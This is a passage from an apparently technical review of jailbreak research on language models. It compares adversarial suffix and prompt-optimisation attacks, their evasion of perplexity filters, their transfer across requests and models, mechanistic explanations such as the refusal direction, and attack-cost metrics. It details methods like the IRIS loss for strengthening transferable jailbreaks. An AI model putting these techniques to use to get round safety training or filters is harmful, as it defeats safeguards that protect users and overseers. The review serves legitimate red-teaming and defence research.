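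Boreiko and colleagues avoided this by rerunning every attack with the filter known to the attacker, so each search looked for text that passed the filter and jailbroke the model.

### How much the limit lowered success

The table gives average success rates over the ten models. Random search is the attack from Andriushchenko's group, and BEAST is the per-request method that JUMP extends.

| Attack | What it searches for | Without the limit | Re-optimised under the limit |
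|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | A suffix of any tokens, used with a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | A suffix of any tokens | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Variations on hand-written templates | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A whole message written by an attacker model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix of tokens proposed by a language model | 10% | 10% |

The attacks ranked in the same order, and none lost more than 7 points. GCG and AutoDAN each lost about a seventh of their success rate. This is surprising because GCG's suffixes are gibberish and AutoDAN's templates are mostly readable. AutoDAN's edits may create some rare pairs, or a difference of a few points may be variation between runs.

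GCG did far better here than in Jain's adaptive test two years earlier, probably in part because the filter was looser. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a set of harmful requests, and their windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. Boreiko's flags 0.1%. On a service with a million messages a day, Jain's filter would raise 89,000 false alarms and Boreiko's 1,000. More of these would fall on messages containing code, web addresses or mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. A provider could hardly use the stricter filter to reject messages outright, so the looser one is the more realistic test. But it doesn't show how the attacks would rank if a service used a strict filter only to select messages for further checks, as Jain's group suggest.

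The study also found lower success rates against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers reported. The limit can't explain much of that, since GCG averaged only 28% without it. The choice of target models and the safe system prompt are more likely causes.

### Whether suffix search deserves the credit

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on discrete optimisation (searching over tokens or text for the best score) significantly outperform recent attacks based on language models. The average rates are consistent with this conclusion, but they don't show that suffix search causes the difference.

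Random search accounts for nearly all of the lead, and it is a hybrid that combines a suffix with a template people wrote and tuned. GCG uses no template, so it is the cleaner test of suffix search, and it finished only 5 points ahead of AutoDAN. It did better than AutoDAN on six of the ten models, which is weak evidence of a real difference, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten about 38% of the time. Random search finished 58 points ahead of GCG, more than ten times GCG's lead over AutoDAN. Whatever separates random search from GCG therefore matters much more in this study than whether the text is readable.

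The template is the obvious candidate, but its contribution varies greatly between models. In their original tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the template alone succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B, 90% to Phi-3-Mini and 100% to Nemotron-4-340B, so a suffix could add little or nothing on these models. On the Llama models, however, the template failed without the search. The *TROPT* tests also point to the template, since even a meaningless suffix usually worked inside it.

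The two suffix attacks also differ in their search procedures and target replies, which could account for part of the 58 points. These differences seem unlikely to account for most of it, because random search has less information than GCG, which uses gradients. A direct test would be to run GCG inside the template and random search without it, both under the limit. Using the same template as a seed text for AutoDAN would show whether prompt optimisation gains as much from it.

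The conclusion also depends on how one groups the attacks. BEAST takes its candidate tokens from a language model but chooses between them by the target's loss, so it could belong to either group. AutoDAN's genetic algorithm is also a form of discrete optimisation. If both count as discrete optimisation, that group's results range from 10% to 82%, and PAIR, the only attack left in the other group, does better than BEAST.

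Nasr and colleagues give almost the opposite advice. They call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text, including a genetic algorithm whose mutations come from a language model. They didn't compare the families under equal conditions either, since they chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. They report both kinds of attack on only one jailbreak defence, where a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks reached 98% and a gradient-based attack reached 96%. These results suggest that a well-resourced search can succeed with either kind of text.

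### What this leaves unknown about universal prompts

All five attacks in Boreiko's study ran a new search for each request. The results therefore measure how much the limit lowers the success rate when an attacker can use a different text for each request. The limit could lower a universal prompt's success rate much more, because a single text has to satisfy the limit and work on many requests. Suppose the limit leaves only ten usable suffixes, each working on a different tenth of the requests. A perfect per-request search succeeds on every request, because one of the ten always works. The best universal suffix succeeds on only 10%, even if a suffix that broke the limit would have reached 80%.

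A universal suffix could also pass the filter after one request and fail after another. The windows at the join contain the last words of the request and the first tokens of the suffix, so their scores change with every request. A per-request search has only one join to check.

Some evidence suggests that requiring readable text weakens universal prompts more than per-request suffixes. Hsu and colleagues' universal set lost much of its success on the Llama models when they filtered for low perplexity, although they used a different measure and aimed for much more natural text than Boreiko's limit requires. The per-request GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues found to be partly universal came from searches without any such limit. Suffixes restricted to more common pairs might work just as well on other requests, or they might depend more on the request they were made for.

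*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) comes closest to testing universal suffixes directly. It passed them through a neural perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 and concluded that such a filter is not enough by itself against universal suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions. The suffixes did not have the same advantage against Llama Guard 3, which judges the meaning of the reply instead of the fluency of the prompt. The success rates, averaged over 13 models, are for an ensemble of eight attempts, so they are higher than a single suffix would achieve. The filter scored the request and suffix together, so an ordinary request can partly offset the high perplexity of an unusual suffix. The paper suggests scoring the suffix separately but doesn't test this, and a real service would first have to work out where the request ends.

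## Generalising to new requests and other models

Universal suffixes usually work on new requests but often fail on other models. A published claim that an attack is universal can refer to generalisation across requests or across models.

A test can use training or held-out requests, and either the source model or another model. A request should count as held-out only if it had no influence on the final text, which rules out using it to pick the best of several finished candidates. The table sorts earlier results by request and model, and includes two studies that disagree about suffixes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer between 13 open models. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a suffix optimised on a single request also works on others.

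| | Source model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| **Training requests** | Zou and colleagues: 100% on Vicuna-7B, 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat; Biswas and colleagues' universal suffix; Alotaibi and Ahmed's shared attack; Huang and colleagues' first experiment | Meade and colleagues' main transfer test; Huang and colleagues' first experiment, repeated on other models |
| **Held-out requests** | Zou and colleagues: 98% on Vicuna-7B, 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat; Meade and colleagues' test on new subjects; Hsu and colleagues' test of JUMP | Zou and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' tests on commercial models |

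Someone may copy a published suffix or prompt and use it for a new request on a service its author never attacked. Only tests with held-out requests on other models measure how well this works.

When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on new requests, the success rate fell by 2 points on Vicuna-7B and 4 points on Llama-2. Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes per model and found a somewhat larger drop. Average success fell from 88.5% to 75.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 50.0% to 38.0% on Llama-2. Their best Llama-2 suffix reached 59.7% on held-out requests, well below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported. Success rates varied between suffixes with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the 84% may have come from an unusually good run.

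Suffixes can also carry over to new subjects. Meade's group optimised suffixes on 25 requests, then tested them on 25 more from the same collection and on four other test sets, including one on hate speech. On the four models the group studied most closely, the suffixes worked better on the 25 new requests than on the original 25, nearly as well on three of the other sets, and clearly worse on the fourth. The examples printed from that fourth set include a harmless geography question, so part of the drop may come from questions that have no harmful answer.

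### The dispute over other models

Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on 388 held-out requests to commercial models. The table gives the success rates.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two optimised on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
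| Any of four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row supports the paper's claim of broad transfer, but it counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. The fourth was the other three joined together. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight sampled replies per attempt, which gave each request up to 32 chances. None of the three original suffixes reached a 50% success rate on any of the five models, although the combined suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5. Adding Guanaco as a source model raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

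Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes for each of the same combinations of source models and tested them on open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate over the plain request, as judged by Llama Guard. The suffixes transferred to some models, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The test used the same requests as the optimisation, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failure to transfer.

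The three resistant models were all trained on ratings or comparisons of replies, while most of the more vulnerable ones were only trained to imitate example answers. To study this difference, Meade's group trained a basic Llama-2-7B to imitate the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests across five test sets, fewer than Starling's 1.0%, but GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps. A model can therefore refuse plain requests reliably and still have little resistance to an optimised suffix.

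Optimising directly on preference-trained models often failed too. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 points, and two of them produced no harmful replies. This makes the transfer result harder to interpret, because a suffix that fails on its source model is unlikely to work on others. Many searches had not converged when they stopped after 24 hours. Later attacks broke Llama 2 far more often, so the study is better evidence that GCG is unreliable than that these models are safe.

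The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that works on most other models, not that transferable suffixes don't exist. They also saw transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. Zou's results show that some runs find suffixes that work on several models.

### Universal suffixes from a single request

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler way to find a universal suffix. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 requests, then tested each suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, a suffix succeeded on the request it was optimised for 34% of the time, while the best suffix succeeded on 88% of all requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. The best suffixes also transferred well to Vicuna (94%) and two versions of Mistral (92% and 82%), but poorly to the Llama models.

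Choosing the best of 50 suffixes and reporting its success rate on the same requests inflates that rate. If every suffix had a true success rate of 50%, the best of 50 would typically score about 66% by chance. Luck alone can't explain 88%, so some suffixes were much more universal than others. The 18% on Llama-3 is weaker evidence of such a difference.

Surprisingly, these suffixes did better on average on other requests than on the ones they were made for. Huang's group suggest this happens because GCG often gets stuck in a poor solution for the request it is optimising. Some requests also produced better suffixes than others across ten repeated runs, so the choice of training request matters.

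Huang and colleagues then changed what the search optimises. Earlier research had identified a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Activations that point strongly in this direction usually lead to a refusal. Their method, IRIS, penalises them:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-(1-\beta)\log p\big(y\mid C(s,q)\big)+\beta\sum_{h}\big(\hat r^{\top}h\big)^2 .$$

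Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, and the sum covers the activations $h$ at the last input token in every layer. The target reply $y$ is the model's own output when the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations. With $\beta=0.75$, the penalty has three times the weight of the usual loss.

In per-request attacks on Llama-3, IRIS raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58%. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the rate to 50% even when the target was an ordinary opening that agrees to the request.

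The next table covers 50 held-out requests. Llama-3 was the source model throughout, and each figure is for the best single text out of 50.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3 with circuit breakers | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% | – | – |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% | 74% | 90% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% | 34% | 70% |
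| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% | 46% | 56% |

Ordinary GCG suffixes barely transferred to the GPT-4 models, even after selection from 50. This agrees with Meade's result and limits the paper's claim that single-request suffixes are inherently transferable. IRIS made GCG much stronger, but AutoDAN's more readable text still did better on every GPT model. AutoDAN's hand-written starting template may explain much of that advantage. On the two models with circuit breakers, GCG with IRIS did better than AutoDAN with IRIS.

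The paper's formula for choosing the best text does not specify which model's replies are used. If they came from the target model, the attacker had already queried it 2,500 times (50 texts, each tried on 50 training requests), which is much more access than a pure transfer attack needs.

On HarmBench, a different set of requests, the success rate with AutoDAN and IRIS was 88% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 73% on GPT-4o mini, 56% on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4. These rates are 2 to 26 points lower than those in the table, but the judge was also different.

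### Retests on newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is a more recent test, but its suffixes are meant to make an agent follow hidden instructions rather than answer harmful requests. It optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Success rates were roughly 22% to 36% on other Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a universal suffix succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for suffixes optimised on single tasks. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the gap between model families is too large to be explained by the small sample.

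*SlotGCG* reports strong transfer to held-out requests and commercial models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method inserts tokens between the words of a request, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary suffix would transfer equally well.

Suffixes can fail even on a modified copy of the model they were optimised on. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on a base model never worked on a version with LoRA, a small set of extra trained weights. But suffixes optimised directly on the adapted version failed too, so the extra weights had made it harder to attack in general.

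Suffixes can also work less well on new requests than the early studies suggested. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 GCG suffixes from five source models on new requests. The suffixes succeeded less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna result is surprising because Zou's suffix had reached 98% on a model of that name. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues optimised their suffix on 25 requests together, while each of these was optimised on a single request.

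In *AnchorRep*, suffixes with a high final loss worked on 71.3% of new requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low final loss. The paper suggests that longer optimisation fits a suffix to the wording of its own request. This would be consistent with the overfitting to source models that Zou's group saw. But the 15 suffixes came from five models, so the high-loss and low-loss suffixes may also have differed in how easy their models were to attack.

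### How a suffix takes over the start of the reply

Two studies from 2025 examined models' internal workings to explain why some suffixes generalise. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. They focused on the chat markers between the user's message and the reply, because the model starts its answer from there.

Blocking attention from the suffix to these markers made almost all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. A reverse test used 300 pairs of prompts, each containing a failed and a successful prompt for the same request. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one made the failed prompt succeed in most cases.

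To measure how strongly a suffix controls this point, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last marker into a contribution from each earlier token. If $Y_T$ is the total contribution of a group of tokens $T$, its dominance is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), and the dominance scores are 0.7 for the suffix, 0.1 for the request and 0.2 for everything else. The scores add up to 1, so a higher score for the suffix leaves less for the request. In the upper half of the model, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, and the request's influence had almost disappeared.

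More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so it was not simply a result of the jailbreaks succeeding.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the attention itself, which provides much stronger evidence than the correlation alone. They added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the markers, and optimised each suffix on one request. Average success across other requests rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the markers cut GCG's success from 60%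 to between 9% and 24%, while the models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.2 points.

### How far a suffix moves the model from refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looks at where the activations end up. The study optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. If $a_q$ is the activation for a request alone, $a_{qs}$ the activation with the suffix added and $v$ the refusal direction, the push of a suffix is

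$$\Delta=\langle a_q,v\rangle-\langle a_{qs},v\rangle.$$

The study also measured how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction and how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to that direction.

Push had the most consistent effect. For a combination with a 5% chance of success and average values on the other measures, increasing push by one standard deviation would raise the chance to about 53% on Qwen 2.5, but only 13% on Llama 3.2. Requests that strongly activate the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Sideways movement helped on two models and hurt on the other two.

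Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in the suffix's success. This helps explain how a suffix made for a request about one subject can work on a request about another. The suffix mainly acts on the model's tendency to refuse, which many requests trigger in a similar way.

The regression gave similar results for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no pattern could be seen. The account is therefore better supported for new requests than for new models. Each model has its own refusal direction, so a suffix that pushes one model away from refusing may not do the same to the other.

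When the study added a reward for push to GCG's loss, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, a 50% relative increase but only 0.7 percentage points. Stronger rewards made the attack worse than it was without the reward. IRIS gives better evidence that acting on the refusal direction can strengthen an attack.

The two accounts are compatible. A suffix could affect the start of the reply through attention to the chat markers, and that effect could be the push away from refusal.

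Neither study tested optimised readable prompts. Ben-Tov and colleagues did compare hand-written jailbreak suffixes with GCG's and found them less dominant. Readable prompts may therefore rely less on attention, or work in another way. Adding IRIS to AutoDAN raised success on all four GPT models, which offers a clue about the refusal account. But IRIS changed the target reply as well as adding the penalty, and the researchers reported only how often the prompts worked, not how they moved the GPT models' activations. Measuring dominance and push on successful readable prompts would test both explanations directly.

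### Whether readable prompts generalise better

Readable prompts also seem to work well on new requests. JUMP's success rates were about as high on test requests as on training ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used an algorithm that learns by trial which of several ready-made jailbreaks works best. Learning on requests from different subjects changed the average success rate by at most about 6% across 15 models. An attacker could therefore choose a jailbreak by testing it on one kind of request, then use it for another.

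The evidence on other models is mixed. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) moved optimised natural-language prompts between five models and reported success rates of 76% to 96%. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), prompts optimised on two reasoning models succeeded on 80% to 100% of requests to four other models. Both studies appear to use each prompt only with the request it was made for. If so, they show that readable text can transfer between models, but not that the same text works for many requests.

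*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found much less transfer. Its evolved attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation of Gemma they were optimised against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. The paper's first version reported much higher transfer rates because it counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. On Gemma 3, for example, 44% to 46% of replies to transferred attacks were not refusals, but only 4.5% to 6.7% were harmful. The evolved attacks were also fairly weak on the models they were optimised against, which may be another reason they transferred poorly, since Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer better.

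An experiment with chess puzzles shows the same unevenness without any dispute over what counts as harmful. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for solving the puzzles with six optimisers, including the three that Shamsi and colleagues had used against safety training. They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it unchanged on seven others.

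Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved the target's accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt from Jev 1.13 improved accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than the average from any optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

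Many of the changes are small enough to be noise. Lesort and colleagues also chose the source prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, which inflates the gains on the source models. And a chess prompt doesn't have to overcome a refusal, so the proportion of successful transfers is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Still, a large gain on the source model did not predict which prompt would help other models, so an evaluator can't assume that the strongest readable jailbreak on one model will be the strongest on another.

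### Why a borrowed suffix is a weak baseline

Reusing a published GCG suffix as the baseline for a new attack is much easier than running GCG, but it can understate how well GCG works. One research group reported a success rate of about 3% for such suffixes on Vicuna-13B. A reader pointed out that the original paper's rates were above 95% and asked whether the new judge was stricter. The researchers replied that they had relied too much on the claim that suffixes transfer, and had reused existing ones without optimising them again for the model and request. They then added results for GCG optimised on each request, which were in line with those of other effective jailbreaks, and kept the old results under a separate name.

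The 3% correctly measured how well old suffixes transferred, but it was almost no evidence of how strong GCG is. If a study optimises a readable prompt on the target and compares it with a borrowed suffix, the readable prompt has an advantage unrelated to readability. A fair baseline would give GCG the same target and training requests. On a closed model, where GCG can't run, both methods could instead optimise on the same source model and transfer their results.

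Reusing more suffixes doesn't reliably raise the success rate. Huang and colleagues tried all 50 of their GCG suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o.

Borrowed suffixes are still the right test for a developer who wants to know whether public attacks work on a new model.

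## Measuring what an attack costs

The resources an attack uses can be measured in computation, calls to the target model, calls to an attacker model, time, money or human work. The ranking of attacks can reverse when the measure changes. For example, an attacker who optimises a suffix on an open model may run that model hundreds of thousands of times and then call the target service once. This attack would rank among the highest in computation and the lowest in target calls. Universal prompts are harder still to measure because the result of one search can be used for any number of requests.

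### What each unit leaves out

FLOPs, or floating-point operations, count the arithmetic that models perform, whatever hardware they run on. The table compares them with the other common units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Arithmetic by every model in the attack | How often the provider sees the attack, whether steps can run in parallel |
| Target calls | Replies requested from the target | Work on the attacker's own machines, length of prompts and replies |
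| Attacker-model calls | Drafts and rewrites | Size and skill of the attacker model, calls to filters and judges |
| Time | The wait for a result | Speed of the hardware and the code |
| Money | Bills for hardware or an interface | Failed development runs, tools the attacker already has |
| Human effort | Hours spent writing and choosing prompts | Skill acquired earlier |

A time limit gives an attack more attempts on a faster machine. BEAST normally stops after one minute, but Boreiko and colleagues replaced this rule because it made BEAST impossible to compare with other attacks. Reported times can also omit part of the work. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) compares attacks by the average time to produce one prompt, excluding one-time preparation or training, which leaves out most of the computing time for a method that does most of its work in advance.

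Cost in money is easier to interpret, but the total depends on which work is counted. *FlipJev* (2026) describes searches for suffixes against a model that returns probabilities for set questions instead of chatting. The listed studies cost about $92, while the whole project, including development runs, cost about $136, so about a third of the money went on work outside those studies.

Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models that resisted every attempt, they could give only a lower bound. These figures are for an attacker who already has the group's tools. They also exclude the cost of acquiring expertise, though an attacker who knew as much as the group's expert would need to test only about a twelfth as many combinations on Grok.

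Few studies measure human effort. A hand-written template requires no FLOPs or calls before its first use, even if someone spent weeks writing it. Studies could at least record the hours spent and the number of versions abandoned.

### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG, PAIR and a template attack by the FLOPs each used. The template attack picks one of eight hand-written disguises at random for every attempt.

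The calculation starts from a standard estimate. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. One step of each attack then costs

$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J,$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A,$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}}=(128+3)\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}+2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J.$$

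$N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the sizes of the target, judge and attacker models. The lengths are $L_{\text{gen}}$ for the reply, $L_J$ for the judge's input, $L_A$ for the text the attacker model processes, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ for the request and suffix combined. GCG tests 128 candidates per step here, a quarter as many as in Zou's original version, and computing the gradient takes as much compute as testing three more candidates.

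The next table covers one step for a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each. It uses lengths in the middle of the reported ranges: 250 tokens for the reply, 2,000 for the judge's input and 100 for the request with its suffix. The attacker model has 7 billion parameters and is assumed to handle 1,000 tokens, because the paper gives no typical value. A TFLOP is $10^{12}$ FLOPs.

| Part of the step | Template | PAIR | GCG |
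|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and gradient | – | – | 210 TFLOPs |
| Target's reply | 4 TFLOPs | 4 TFLOPs | 4 TFLOPs |
| Judge | 32 TFLOPs | 32 TFLOPs | 32 TFLOPs |
| Attacker model | – | 14 TFLOPs | – |
| Total | 36 TFLOPs | 50 TFLOPs | 246 TFLOPs |

The judge accounts for almost nine tenths of the cost of a template step. A GCG step costs about 7 times as much as a template step with the judge included, and about 54 times as much without it. Attackers who read the replies themselves don't need a judge, and GCG can run for hundreds of steps without one. Including a judge in every attack's cost therefore makes the gap between GCG and templates look much smaller than it would be for many attackers.

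The formulas also count the tokens the target model generates but not those in its prompt, so a long template adds no more to the total than a short one.

### Risk against compute

An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests cost less than hard ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ steps against the average computation spent per request,

$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i)}c_t,$$

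where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $t_i$ is the step at which request $i$ first succeeds.

Suppose each step of an attack uses 10 TFLOPs, and the attack is run on four requests. It succeeds on the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 4, but never on the fourth. After one step, it has broken 25% of the requests using an average of 10 TFLOPs per request. After two steps it has broken 50% using 17.5, so reaching 50% risk takes 17.5 TFLOPs per request. After four steps it has broken 75% using 27.5. By step 10 the average has risen to 42.5 TFLOPs but the success rate is still 75%, because the attack keeps running on the fourth request.

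The main results come from 200 requests and ten random seeds. Each cell gives the computation needed to reach 50% risk, followed by the success rate after ten steps. The table lists Tulu 3 as a base model and after each later stage of training: SFT (imitating example answers), DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and RLVR (reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

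| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B Base | 59 TFLOPs, 100% | 11 TFLOPs, 100% | 9 TFLOPs, 100% |
| Tulu3-8B SFT | Not reached, 31% | Not reached, 42% | 52 TFLOPs, 50% |
| Tulu3-8B DPO | 521 TFLOPs, 52% | 80 TFLOPs, 75% | 41 TFLOPs, 67% |
| Tulu3-8B RLVR | 504 TFLOPs, 54% | 72 TFLOPs, 79% | 26 TFLOPs, 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 TFLOPs, 99% | 16 TFLOPs, 99% | 8 TFLOPs, 99% |
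| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 TFLOPs, 81% | 34 TFLOPs, 97% | 13 TFLOPs, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 TFLOPs, 73% | 39 TFLOPs, 97% | 23 TFLOPs, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached, 36% | 31 TFLOPs, 98% | 21 TFLOPs, 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 TFLOPs, 67% | 45 TFLOPs, 75% | 25 TFLOPs, 83% |

On the DPO model, GCG needed about 13 times as much computation as templates to break half the requests. PAIR needed twice as much as templates but broke more requests by the tenth step, so the ranking of these two depends on where on the curve they are compared. Results on this model were similar for a second set of 100 requests: 483 TFLOPs for GCG, 89 for PAIR and 37 for templates.

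Tulu 3 was hardest to break after SFT, and the two later training stages made it more vulnerable. Safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The paper suggests this happened because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

An average over all requests can also hide categories of harm that are much easier to attack. On the SafeRL model, the cost of reaching 50% risk with templates varied about fivefold between categories, so an attacker interested in only the easiest category would face a cost well below the average.

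In the Qwen2.5 results, larger models resisted GCG better than they resisted templates within ten steps, but the gap is much narrower than the FLOPs suggest. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Much of that difference comes from the compute used per step. By the paper's formulas, a GCG step takes about five times as many FLOPs on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model. A template step takes only about a tenth more, because the judge accounts for most of the compute with both models. The number of steps must therefore have risen about fourfold for GCG and 2.5-fold for templates.

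### What ten steps can show

Every attack in this study stopped after at most ten steps. That is a reasonable limit for templates, but attackers commonly run GCG for hundreds of steps. Ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280 trials, half a percent of the 256,000 in a standard run by Zou's group. "Not reached" therefore means that GCG had not succeeded on half the requests after this small fraction of a standard run. For the DPO model, 521 TFLOPs is the compute needed to reach 50% success in this set-up, but we can't tell from this figure how high success would go in a full run.

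The evaluators probably set this limit to save computing time. Ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an hour or less for PAIR or templates. At the same rate, 500 steps would take 150 to 500 hours for each model and seed.

Some early successes may have little to do with optimisation. In the paper's example of the template attack, a template that failed at step 2 worked when the attack happened to pick it again at step 10. Because replies vary randomly, any method that gets ten of them has more chances to succeed. Sending the plain request ten times without a suffix would show how much of GCG's early success comes from the suffix.

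In the printed PAIR example, the attack starts with a request for help with downloading pirated files undetected and ends at step 10 with a question about sharing open-source software. The model gave harmless advice, which the judge counted as a successful jailbreak. The judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it couldn't detect the change of subject. If this happened often, PAIR's cost per harmful answer is higher than the table implies.

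The reported totals are also lower than the formulas predict. Tulu3-Base has no safety training, so the attacks probably succeeded at the first step, and its entries should be close to the compute for one step. The table lists 59 TFLOPs for GCG and 9 for templates. The formulas predict about 246 and 36, roughly four times as much, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The ratios between these two attacks seem safer to use than the absolute figures.

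The paper also gives two different source models for its transfer test. In the set-up description, GCG suffixes are optimised on Tulu3-8B-DPO and tested on Qwen3-8B, but the results section, main table and figure all give Qwen2.5-0.5B as the source. The reported efficiency of 0.0049 successes per TFLOP points to the smaller model. The success rate never exceeded 15%, so the average compute can't have been much above 31 TFLOPs, which is less than one GCG step on an 8B model by either the table or the formulas. The 15% success rate therefore almost certainly describes suffixes from a very small source model after at most ten steps, and is weak evidence of how well suffixes from a longer search on a stronger model would transfer.

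### Counting calls to the target

He et al. measure attacks by target calls instead. They count every reply the attack requests, including refusals, blocked replies and replies used only for exploration. They report ASR@B, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within $B$ calls.

The choice of $B$ can decide which of two attacks looks stronger. TAP uses an attacker model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches, while best-of-N sampling makes random changes to the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, while best-of-N succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP reached 91.5%. The evidence for TAP's early lead is stronger, because that lead was 34 requests and best-of-N's final lead was nine.

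Averages over five target models and a different set of requests show the same reversal. ReNeLLM, in the top row, uses an attacker model to reword the request, then places the result in a ready-made scenario. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied archive of prompts and reuses those that worked.

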